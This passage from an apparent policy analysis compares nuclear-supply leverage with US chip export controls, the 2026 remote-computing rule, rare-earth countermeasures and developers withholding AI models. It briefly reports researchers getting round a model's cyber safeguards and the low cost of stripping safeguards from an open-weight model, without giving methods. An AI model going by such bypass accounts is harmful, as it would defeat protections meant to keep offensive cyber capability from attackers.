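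The United States also has reason to distrust Iran's promises. The IAEA's estimate of about 440 kilograms of missing uranium dates from 13 June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). At 60 per cent enrichment, that would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. Murphy reports that in the quarter before the IAEA board's November meeting, inspectors visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr.

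Mehr News Agency's *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats* reports that Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, told the agency's board that his country would not accept bombing and also hand over details of its sites. Refusing is convenient for a government with something to hide, but a government that only feared another raid might refuse too. Without inspectors, Iran could not prove that it had complied with a new agreement even if it wanted to.

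### How a target can bargain with its own programme

A state that could build a nuclear bomb can seek concessions in return for not building one. In *Atomic Leverage* (2017), the political scientist Tristan Volpe argues that this works in a "sweet spot" between having too little nuclear capability to extract concessions from Washington and having too much. The reason, according to a summary of his work from the Center for Global Security Research at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, is that the more a state threatens to build a bomb, the harder it becomes to promise that it will hold back once it has received the concessions.

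A more advanced nuclear programme can earn Iran a smaller payment from Washington, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an Iranian bomb would do 100 units of harm to American interests. If Iran has only a laboratory, the chance that it builds a bomb might be 5 per cent if Washington refuses to pay and 3 per cent if it pays, so paying is worth at most 2 units to Washington. If Iran has a working enrichment plant under inspection, the chances might be 50 and 10 per cent, and paying is worth up to 40. If it has a large stock of nearly weapons-grade uranium, the chances might be 90 and 75 per cent. The danger is greatest at this stage, but paying is worth only 15 because Iran would probably build the bomb anyway.

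Volpe's sweet spot for bargaining lies around the ability to produce fissile material, according to New Books Network's summary of his 2023 book *Leveraging Latency*. This roughly fits Iran in 2015, which could enrich uranium on a large scale but had not approached weapons grade. Iran obtained both sanctions relief and acceptance of its enrichment programme. Inspection probably widened the range in which it could bargain by making its promise of restraint easier to check.

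By 2026 Iran had more enriched material, fewer working plants and no inspectors at its key sites. It could still alarm other governments but had lost most of its means of reassuring them. A state in Volpe's sweet spot also needs its opponent to prefer making concessions to attacking, and the strikes of 2025 and 2026 show that the opponent may attack instead.

The billions in US aid to Pakistan are weaker evidence for Volpe's argument than they appear. Zia kept both the money and the nuclear programme, but Washington was mainly paying for his help in Afghanistan. Before the Soviet invasion, Washington had cut Pakistan's aid over the same nuclear capability.

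### The causes of failure compared

Leverage failed for more than one reason in each country. In Pakistan, for instance, the main cause was secret procurement before 1980 and Washington's competing goals afterwards. The last column of the table lists the remedy that best fits each cause, though none is certain to work.

| Cause of failure | Where it mattered | Effect in the earlier model | Possible remedy |
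|---|---|---|---|
| Low dependence | Iran after 1995; Pakistan in 1979, with about $60 million in American aid | *L* is small, so the target has little to lose | Bring in the countries it does depend on, as with Iran in 2012 |
| Rival suppliers | Israel, which got its reactor from France; Pakistan, which got help from China | *L* falls and *q*, the chance that the programme succeeds, rises | Common export rules that every major supplier keeps |
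| Secret procurement | Pakistan, through Khan's network | *q* rises, and *p* falls because detection comes late | Controls on parts as well as whole plants, and better intelligence |
| Competing goals | Pakistan from 1980 to 1990; Israel in 1968 and 1969 | *p* falls, because the target expects an exception | Penalties that a president cannot easily waive, though these can also make relief harder to promise |
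| Weak assurance | Iran after 2018 | *a* falls, so compliance brings little reward | Agreements with enough domestic support to outlast a change of president |

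## Withholding AI chips and chipmaking tools

China does not rely on American protection, so any leverage the United States has over Chinese AI companies has to come from supply. The supply of advanced chips and chipmaking tools is more concentrated than almost anything in the nuclear trade. But Washington has not offered to lift its chip controls if China stops a particular kind of AI work, so China has no condition to meet. The controls mostly work by denying Chinese companies the means to build stronger models, much as France's delay denied South Korea its reprocessing plant. They lower *q*, the chance that a programme succeeds in the earlier formula.

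### Where the supply is concentrated

One company usually designs an AI chip and another manufactures it. The manufacturer prints the finest patterns with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly.

| Product | Main makers | Where they are based |
|---|---|---|
| Designs for leading AI chips | Nvidia, AMD, Google and a few others | United States |
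| Fabrication of those chips | TSMC, well ahead of Samsung and Intel | Taiwan, South Korea, United States |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
| Power reactors for export | Companies in about six countries | Russia, China, France, South Korea, United States, Canada |
| Commercial uranium enrichment | Rosatom, CNNC, Orano, Urenco | Russia, China, France, and a British, Dutch and German group |

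Uranium enrichment, like chipmaking, is dominated by a few companies. The main difference is that the four leading enrichers compete with one another, and two of them belong to the Russian and Chinese states, so a country that one refuses may be able to buy from another. Most of the chip companies handle different steps in a single supply chain, and the leading ones are all in the United States or in places that rely on it for defence. China's Huawei designs respectable AI chips, but TSMC is not allowed to make them.

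An EUV machine is also the size of a bus, and ASML's engineers have to install and maintain it. Pakistan's agents assembled an enrichment plant from parts with ordinary uses, but acquiring an EUV machine that way would be much harder.

American law reaches most of the chip supply chain, including factories that no American company owns. Under the "foreign direct product rule", the United States claims control over certain goods that foreigners make with American technology or tools, and every advanced chip factory uses some American technology or tools. A chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan may therefore need an American licence. This resembles the consent right in a nuclear agreement, except that the other government has not signed an agreement. The Netherlands and Japan have since restricted exports of their own chipmaking tools.

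### The rules from 2022 to early 2026

On 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control office, issued the first broad controls. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) describes their aim as restricting exports that would advance China's military modernisation and surveillance. The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it was fast at both calculating and exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its H100 for China that calculated about as fast but exchanged data more slowly.

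BIS closed this gap a year later. According to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), it dropped the data-exchange test and added a limit on "performance density" to stop buyers from combining many small chips instead. It also began to consider where customers were headquartered, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore also needed a licence. In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to more chipmaking equipment and to high-bandwidth memory.

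The main measure in these rules is total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. An H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

In January 2025, the Biden administration tried to control AI chip exports worldwide. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* also covered the unpublished weights of the most advanced closed models. Eighteen allies and partners could buy chips freely, while most other countries faced national caps (Mondaq, *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking*, 2025). The usual cap was equivalent to about 50,000 H100s over three years. Industry and several allies protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

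The Trump administration's policy on direct sales to China changed more than once. In April 2025 it stopped sales of the H20, which Nvidia had designed to fit under the 2023 limits. The H20 has a total processing performance (TPP) of only about 2,400, but its fast memory makes it good at running trained models. In July the administration reversed the decision, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of its revenue from those sales. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip.

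In December President Trump said that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, which calculates as fast as the H100 and nearly seven times as fast as the H20. The following month BIS (2026) replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below both 21,000 TPP and a set memory speed. Its conditions included a check on remote users and a cap on sales to China at half the volume the seller ships to American customers.

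The same rule kept the presumption of denial for chip exports to Chinese companies' sites in third countries. A Shanghai company could therefore have a better chance of getting an H200 delivered to Shanghai than to its own data centre in Malaysia. This difference is hard to justify as a way to limit China's computing power, though regulators may have wanted to know where the chips are.

These reversals also weakened the policy as a threat. The H20 went from legal to banned to legal but taxed within five months, so a Chinese company could not predict whether it would be able to buy American chips. It had good reason to stockpile them when it could and to pay for a Chinese alternative.

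### Renting instead of buying

Chinese companies that could not buy H100 chips could still rent access to them abroad. After the 2022 and 2023 controls, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), and new data centres there sold computing time to Chinese customers. BIS had advised that selling computing time was not an export, because nothing crossed a border.

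BIS changed course in mid-November 2026 and announced a rule to stop companies from getting round the restrictions "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries" (BIS, 2026). The rule took effect on 19 November and formally repealed the diffusion rule, including its control on model weights.

Under its central provision, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips or servers to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters in a restricted country. The same applies to companies whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there. The restricted countries are Macau and those under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites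 a count of 22 embargoed countries.

The rule requires suppliers to find out what checks the data centre makes on its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls them, even indirectly. If the data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, the rule presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use (Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026)). The rule also covers use through intermediaries. If a Singaporean company rents chips to train a model for a Chinese company, that use counts towards the limit.

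This system relies on companies to check their own customers, whereas nuclear safeguards rely on international inspectors. A data centre earns money from its customers, so it has little reason to check them closely. The supplier has more reason to insist on checks because it carries some of the legal risk, but it can only see what the data centre shows it.

The rule can also cover chips already in place. If a data centre starts using them to serve Chinese companies above the threshold, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs permission, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). This can apply even if the owner is a foreign company that had no part in importing the chips, and American companies' data centres abroad are not exempt.

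#### Five more countries

The second main provision requires a licence for nearly all advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever uses them. BIS considers chips sent to these countries more likely than normal to be diverted. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) counts about 45 countries that now face such a requirement. The United Arab Emirates has a looser version, in which BIS presumes it will approve applications and some approved companies need no licence.

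Recipients in the five new countries are exempt if they or their ultimate parents have headquarters in the United States, so an American cloud company can expand in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one. Most of the law firms that analysed the rule say the supplier must report to BIS when the exemption applies, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the reports are monthly. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) instead says the recipient must report.

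BIS will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions, a lower export-control status or penalties on particular companies, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). This threat is leverage in the sense used for nuclear suppliers, because these governments can comply and expect to keep buying chips. Malaysia, for example, wants more data centres and has no other source of comparable chips. Its trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

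#### The deadline and the exemption

Data centres that already served restricted companies on a large scale have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule does not guarantee that BIS will decide in time. Chips already in transit had 30 days to arrive under the old rules, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026).

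One exemption lets a data centre provide any amount of computing power for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content, as long as BIS gets a report. This will help Chinese shopping and video companies. It also makes cheating easier, since the chips that rank videos can train a language model, and reports about their use are unreliable without good checks.

#### Whether the law allows it

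A legal challenge may overturn some or all of the rule. WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked that power, and Congress has not passed the bill. The firm also could not identify the legal prohibition that the 90-day licences are supposed to lift.

BIS now maintains that part of the restriction was already in the 2023 rule, which it says covered chips for a data centre where a Chinese company used more than half of the computing power. It says companies that broke that rule should report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past deals contestable. Guidance that BIS (2026) issued in May gives some support to the narrower point that the headquarters test never lapsed. It told exporters that they still needed licences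 for chips destined for Chinese-headquartered companies, regardless of the diffusion rule's status.

Data-centre owners now face new conditions on equipment they have already bought, as America's reactor customers did after 1978. Some will comply because they need the next generation of chips, but others may decide that American chips are too risky.

### What 12 million TPP amounts to

An H100 or H200 rates about 15,800 TPP, so 12 million TPP is roughly 750 of these chips. Nvidia's newer B200 rates about 36,000 TPP, so the same total is about 330 B200s. The diffusion rule would have let a single buyer import up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, or about 1,700 H100s.

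A stock of 750 chips is small for a frontier developer, but a company that stayed under the threshold could still make a useful model a couple of years behind the leading ones. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the full training of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s. The same run would take about 3,700 hours, or five months, on 750 chips. Development would take longer because developers also run many experiments, and leading models in 2026 need far more computing power.

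The threshold seems to apply to the combined total for all restricted companies at a data centre, so two Chinese customers with 400 H100s each would exceed it together, although neither would alone. The total also spans "linked data centers", meaning sites that share work and data as a single system.

A company could instead rent 700 chips at each of twenty unconnected data centres, or 14,000 in total. It could not use all the chips for one large training run without linking the sites, but it could run copies of a finished model at each site or use the chips for separate experiments. The rule is therefore better suited to preventing large training runs than to limiting how widely Chinese companies use AI.

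The 12 million TPP line is the closest AI equivalent to the IAEA's significant quantity. The IAEA bases its figure on how much nuclear material a bomb requires, but the TPP line doesn't mark a similar threshold, because 750 chips make nothing in particular possible that 700 don't.

### How much computing power China has

Nobody has a reliable count of how much AI computing power each country has. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75 per cent of the performance of the world's AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent. Its data covered only a minority of these supercomputers, and it sorted them by location, so a data centre in Malaysia serving mainly Chinese customers did not count towards China's share.

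According to one estimate from October 2026, 24 per cent of China's AI computing power is rented abroad. If that is right, the total is nearly a third larger than a count of machines inside China would show. The estimate also gives a rough ceiling on what the November rule could remove. If China's computing power would otherwise double every year, losing 24 per cent of it would set the country back by about five months, or less if companies replaced some of the rented chips with Chinese ones or licensed H200s.

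Estimates of smuggling are even less certain. The Center for a New American Security estimated in a 2025 report that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. That range is too wide for officials to tell how well enforcement is working. Smugglers typically buy servers through a company in a third country and forward them with false papers.

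Chinese factories have not made enough AI chips to meet the country's demand. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Huawei's best chip at the time had about four fifths of an H100's TPP, so that output would equal at most about 160,000 H100s. Nvidia was selling millions of chips a year. Kessler had an interest in showing that the controls worked, and outside analysts' estimates were often higher.

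Some of Huawei's output depended on foreign manufacturing. Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million processor dies, the pieces of silicon inside a chip, that reached Huawei through another company. Huawei's best chip used two dies, so this was enough for about a million chips, or five times Kessler's figure for a year's production. TSMC's failure to check this one customer may have helped China's AI industry more than years of smuggling did.

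That loss explains a less noticed part of the November rule. Chip factories now need a licence to release certain AI chips anywhere in the world, unless the designer has BIS approval or qualifies by its location. Even Israeli designers don't qualify by location.

### Slower, but not stopped

The best evidence that the controls hurt Chinese AI companies comes from the companies themselves. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was his company's problem and that money never had been. Yet within months DeepSeek's models came close to the best American ones, and the company had trained its V3 model on H800 chips, which were legal to sell to China until late 2023.

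Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. This gap alone isn't a measure of what the controls achieved, because without them Chinese companies might have been level with American ones, or still a few months behind for other reasons. Some of their recent progress may also have come more from copying from American models than from chips.

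American officials have mostly aimed at delay. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* says the December 2024 rules were aimed at "delaying China's development of advanced AI" and impairing its chip industry. The November 2026 rule's stated purpose is similarly to "undermine the ability" of companies in restricted countries to train advanced models on American chips, as quoted in Johnson (2026), *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*.

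Delay is a more natural goal when withholding chips than when withholding fissile material. A state can't build a bomb with half the plutonium it needs, but a company with half the chips it wants can still train the same model in twice the time, or a smaller one in the same time.

Better methods also reduce the number of chips a given model needs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dangerous capability needs 100 units of computing power today and that the requirement halves every year. A Chinese company limited to 20 units would reach that capability in a little over two years without buying new chips. By then a company with more chips would have moved further ahead, so the controls could preserve a lead without permanently keeping any particular capability out of China.

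How useful a two-year delay is depends on what the United States does with the time. Two years could be enough to build defences against a new kind of cyberattack. But if the worry is that anyone at all might build a certain system, the delay only postpones the problem.

### Why a chip is not like reactor fuel

A fuel supplier keeps its leverage for as long as the reactor runs. Chips need only electricity once they are installed, so a cut-off does not affect those already in a data centre. Some fail each year, but most work for several years.

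A buyer that loses its supply therefore falls behind instead of shutting down. If its computing power starts level with its competitors' and theirs doubles each year while its stock of chips stays fixed, it will have an eighth as much as they do after three years. That is a serious loss for a company trying to lead, but it happens slowly, so a government can hope to replace the supplier before it matters. In the formula, *L* covers only the chips not yet delivered.

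Sellers of chipmaking machines keep more influence after the sale than sellers of chips do, because the machines need spare parts, software and visits from the maker's engineers. The October 2022 US rule barred Americans from supporting advanced chip factories in China without a licence, and several equipment companies withdrew staff within days. Existing machines kept running, but the factories found it harder to fix them and improve output.

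### Location checks and hardware licences

A chip that reported its position could at least expose smuggling. One method uses the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key built into it, and the server measures the delay. If a server in Singapore gets the reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would take at least 17 milliseconds to answer, however good the connection.

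The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would require exported AI chips to have some form of location check. In December 2025, Nvidia said it had built location-checking software that customers could choose to install.

A smuggler could keep the chip offline, but the missing reply would be a warning, and the seller could refuse that customer more chips. Location checks would not prevent renting, since a company in Beijing could still use a chip in Malaysia that passes the check. Detecting this would require checking the customers, which the November rule is meant to make companies do.

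Hardware licensing would go further. A chip would run at full speed only with a digital licence that expires after, say, three months, and the supplier would stop renewing it if the buyer broke the conditions. That would make chips much more like reactor fuel, because a cut-off would reduce the computing power a buyer already has. The United States could also offer to renew licences in return for restraint.

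Nobody has widely adopted locks of this kind, for good reasons. A buyer who physically holds the chip might break the lock, given enough time and skill. An attacker who stole the keys might be able to disable data centres in allied countries. Few governments would want hospitals or banks to run on machines that Washington could slow down during a trade dispute. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected security risks in its H20 chip, including tracking and remote shutdown. Nvidia denied that its chips contained any such features.

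None of this could fully apply to the millions of chips already in use, because a secure version needs new hardware. Licensed chips would take years to make up most of the world's computing power.

### Do the controls speed up China's replacements?

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls a failure in May 2025. He said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 per cent to 50 per cent in four years, and that the restrictions had given Chinese rivals the incentive and government backing to catch up. Nvidia had billions of dollars of sales at stake, but the argument doesn't depend on its motives. Before the controls, Chinese internet companies had little reason to buy a slower Huawei chip with worse software. Once they could not rely on Nvidia, they had to help Huawei improve.

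If this is right, the controls weaken the leverage they depend on. As China's chips improve, *L* falls, until a threat to withhold American ones has no force. France and China each became an alternative source of fuel for Tarapur, and a Chinese chip industry could similarly supply countries that dislike American conditions.

Supporters of the controls usually reply that China decided to replace foreign chips long before 2022. It set up a national investment fund for the industry in 2014, and its Made in China 2025 plan, published in 2015, set targets for self-sufficiency. Beijing also discouraged purchases of the H20 when Washington allowed them, which suggests that it would protect its own chipmakers even if the United States sold freely. Demand from Chinese customers also can't make up for the lack of EUV lithography machines. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, has had to make its best chips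 with older machines, which takes more steps and produces more faulty chips.

Both sides have a point, because chips and tools raise different problems. Refusing to sell chips gives Chinese manufacturers a captive market, which they would struggle to supply if they were also refused tools. Withholding chips but selling tools would be the worst combination, and the United States came closer to it in the first years than it probably intended, because Chinese factories bought large amounts of foreign equipment before the rules tightened. Selling some chips but refusing tools would keep Chinese companies dependent for longer but let them train better models in the meantime, a dilemma nuclear suppliers also face when they sell reactors.

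So far the tool controls seem to have set China back more than the extra motivation to build its own tools has helped it, but that could change. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype EUV machine, partly with components from older ASML machines. It could produce extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made working chips, and the government was aiming for 2028. ASML took nearly two decades to get from prototype to commercial production, although China has the advantage of knowing that the method works.

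### China's use of rare earths in 2025

The United States also depends on China. China refines about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in the strong magnets inside cars, aircraft and missiles. On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, Beijing began requiring export licences for seven of these metals and for magnets that contain them. It issued the licences slowly, and within about two months some carmakers had stopped production lines for lack of magnets.

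Washington responded by restricting exports of chip-design software to China, among other things. After talks in London in June, China promised to approve more exports, and the United States lifted the software restrictions in early July. Later that month, the administration allowed H20 sales again, three months after defending the ban as a matter of national security. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the decision was part of the deal over magnets.

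The second round began on 29 September, when BIS extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to any business in which they own at least half. This would have caught thousands of Chinese subsidiaries. On 9 October China announced much wider rare-earth controls, which would have covered some foreign products with even tiny amounts of Chinese material. China borrowed this idea from the American foreign direct product rule. Trump threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff, then met President Xi Jinping in South Korea on 30 October.

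The United States and China each suspended their new measures for a year. The American ownership rule was suspended from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). China had therefore used its own supply to delay an American export control. India had only partial success in this when it threatened to drop the safeguards at Tarapur.

Rare earths gave China quick leverage because factories use them up. A carmaker without magnets has to stop production within weeks, while a Chinese AI company without new chips can keep using its old ones for years. If each side cut the other off, the United States would feel the effects sooner, even if China eventually lost more.

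China's advantage should shrink as other countries open mines and refineries, though that will probably take most of a decade for the scarcer metals. It already has limits. China won concessions on the H20, design software and the ownership rule, but the controls on EUV machines and high-bandwidth memory stayed in place through both rounds.

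## Withholding access to AI models

A company that can't get enough chips to train a leading model may still be able to use someone else's. The developer of that model is then the supplier, and its leverage depends mostly on whether it keeps the model on its own servers or hands over the weights.

### Hosted models and released weights

With hosted access, the model runs on servers that the developer owns or rents, and the customer never receives a copy. The customer sends requests through a website or an API (application programming interface, which lets one program use another) and gets back only the answers. The developer can see which account sent a request and what it asked for, and can close the account within minutes. It can also withhold one ability and leave the rest available. For example, Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, uses classifiers, smaller AI systems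 that monitor conversations and block harmful cybersecurity requests, according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*.

A developer that releases the weights gives up nearly all of this control. Customers run the model on their own computers, where the developer can't monitor it or switch it off. The developer can then withhold only later versions. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) point out that users can adapt a downloaded model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. They also put the cost of removing the safeguards from one recent Chinese model at a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

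A supplier that leases reactor fuel takes back the used fuel and the plutonium in it, which a customer that bought the fuel would keep. Hosting an AI model gives the supplier more control than leasing fuel, because the customer never holds the model. The supplier has less control over released weights than over fuel it has sold, since users can copy the weights and don't use them up.

Withdrawing hosted access also works much faster than a fuel or chip embargo, because the customer loses the model as soon as the developer closes the account. How much this hurts the customer depends on what it can switch to.

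### Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned companies

By 2025 Anthropic already refused to serve companies based in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but some Chinese companies were using Claude through subsidiaries registered elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban that September to any organisation more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those countries. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force such companies to share data or help the intelligence services. It also worried that they would use Claude for distillation (training a model on another model's outputs).

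The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, named ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba among the companies that could be affected. TRT World reported in *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) that the ban could cost Anthropic hundreds of millions of dollars.

All three companies had their own models to use instead. American developers had kept their products out of China for years, which had encouraged Chinese companies to build replacements, as Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) notes. A year later Alibaba was supplying models to an American company, Airbnb, which told Congress that it uses them in customer support.

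The ban also gave Chinese companies no reason to change their behaviour. A subsidiary could regain access only by changing owners, so promising never to distil Claude would not have helped. Like the chip controls, the ban was an attempt to deny Chinese companies something useful.

### Mythos, Fable and Astra

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic decided that its Claude Mythos Preview model was too good at breaking into computer systems for general release. It gave access only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software.

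In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a limited group. Both used the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards. Within days, Amazon researchers found a way round Fable's safeguards that let them hunt for software flaws and write code to exploit them. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

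National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes this as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Customers could still use Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8. Those whose software automatically called Fable had to find and redirect each connection.

The government first let about 100 American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it lifted the controls altogether, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). By then the cut-off had changed the supplier's behaviour, since Anthropic had blocked most uses of the Amazon technique and offered officials earlier access to new models. Anthropic still maintained that most of its other models could have found the same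 flaw.

OpenAI followed a similar policy in September with GPT-6 Astra, which it rated a critical cybersecurity risk under its own rules. The company limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The version for ordinary customers refuses advanced cyber requests, but they can still use Astra for everything else and can take refused requests to a less restrictive model.

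### OpenAI's threat to cut off Cursor

OpenAI's dispute with SpaceX came closer to bargaining. SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, bought the coding tool Cursor in August 2026. Cursor lets programmers choose among models from several developers, and OpenAI had supplied it for nearly four years.

On 28 August OpenAI gave notice that it would end its contract with Cursor on 12 November and would supply no new models in the meantime. The contract let OpenAI cancel for a limited time after a change of ownership. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* says the company cancelled because it was not confident that SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms of service. Musk had admitted in court that xAI trained its own models on the outputs of OpenAI's models.

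The threat looked weak at first, and Musk wrote that he "couldn't care less". Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said that OpenAI served 5 per cent of the tool's customers, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026), though other outlets give the figure as 5 per cent of traffic. Within hours Anthropic announced that it would provide more computing power for Claude in Cursor (Euronext, 2026). Programmers who wanted OpenAI's models could also have kept many of the functions by connecting their own OpenAI accounts (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November*, 2026).

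Truell's company nevertheless began talks with OpenAI. On 12 November OpenAI extended Cursor's access without giving a new end date, and on 2 December the two sides announced a new agreement. Cursor, by then renamed Grok Build, kept access to OpenAI's models and gained Astra. In return, SpaceX accepted stronger protections covering its use of the models and their outputs, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

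It is hard to say who gave way, because the companies have not published the terms. Outsiders also can't tell whether the new protections would stop SpaceX from distilling OpenAI's models again. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays TechCrunch's guesses that OpenAI wanted more revenue before its stock market listing and that SpaceX hoped to sell it data-centre capacity. Neither company has confirmed this. In public, OpenAI moved further, from refusing Cursor any new model to supplying its best one.

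### Did anyone stop developing anything?

Nobody has shown that any of these withdrawals made a customer or a state stop developing a capability. Chinese companies kept building models, and SpaceX kept building Grok. OpenAI may have obtained, at most, a promise about copying.

Only the dispute over Cursor came close to testing the threat, though, because the other restrictions did not offer access in return for restraint. A developer would also find it hard to make such an offer. The United States could ask South Korea to cancel a particular plant and then check whether it had, but OpenAI can't see inside a competitor's data centre. An agreement between two rivals to limit their research might also break competition law.

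The selection effect in Miller's work on sanctions applies here too. A company that is caught distilling Claude makes the news, but one that decides against it for fear of losing its account leaves no public record. The threat of losing access may therefore prevent some copying that nobody hears about.

### How long a refusal matters

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best models of any kind. In July the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months.

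If the lag stays at four months, a customer that loses access to a brand-new model can download something equally good about four months later. If the model is already three months old, the wait is only about one month. A customer that loses access to all future models stays four months behind for as long as the ban lasts. That could ruin a company whose competitors all have the newest model, but a government that wants one particular capability only has to wait. In the earlier formula, *L* is the value of a few months' head start, which is much less than the value of having AI at all.

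An example from 2026 fits AISI's range. In September, five months after Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, a Chinese company on the US trade blacklist, could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview. The developer competes with Zhipu, but the US standards institute NIST also judged the model the most capable open-weight model yet at cyber tasks.

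Five months can still help defenders. A bank with early access to Mythos could repair its software before criminals had a comparable tool, but it would have to act quickly, and most banks did not have access. In late September and early October, an attacker broke into several large South Korean financial institutions. The House committees cite public reports that the attacker used a Chinese testing tool running on a DeepSeek model, which no American developer could have switched off.

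These estimates are averages, and the real gap could be larger. A model that matches the leaders on tests may be less reliable at long, messy jobs. Developers also use their best models internally before releasing them, so a lag measured from public release would understate their lead. The wait also depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish their weights. Some of their newer licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models.

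### Rivals, theft and distillation

A refused customer can sometimes turn to another developer instead of waiting for an open-weight model. Anthropic's offer to Cursor shows the same two-seller problem as the nuclear trade, in which one supplier's refusal gives another a chance to sell. American developers do cooperate when they share an interest. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began exchanging information about distillation in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. They have less reason to turn away the same paying customers, and Chinese developers have no reason to join them.

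A developer permanently loses control of a model once someone steals its weights. A. Q. Khan needed years and a large purchasing network to turn stolen centrifuge designs into enriched uranium, but someone who steals a model needs only enough chips to run it. Weights can also leak after a limited release. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online.

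Distillation copies part of a model without breaking into anything. The copier sends a hosted model many questions, collects the answers and any reasoning it can get, and trains its own model to respond the same way. This is cheaper than working out good answers from scratch, but the copier still needs a decent model to start with and chips to train it on. Distillation also tends to leave the copier behind the original, so it narrows the lag more easily than it removes it.

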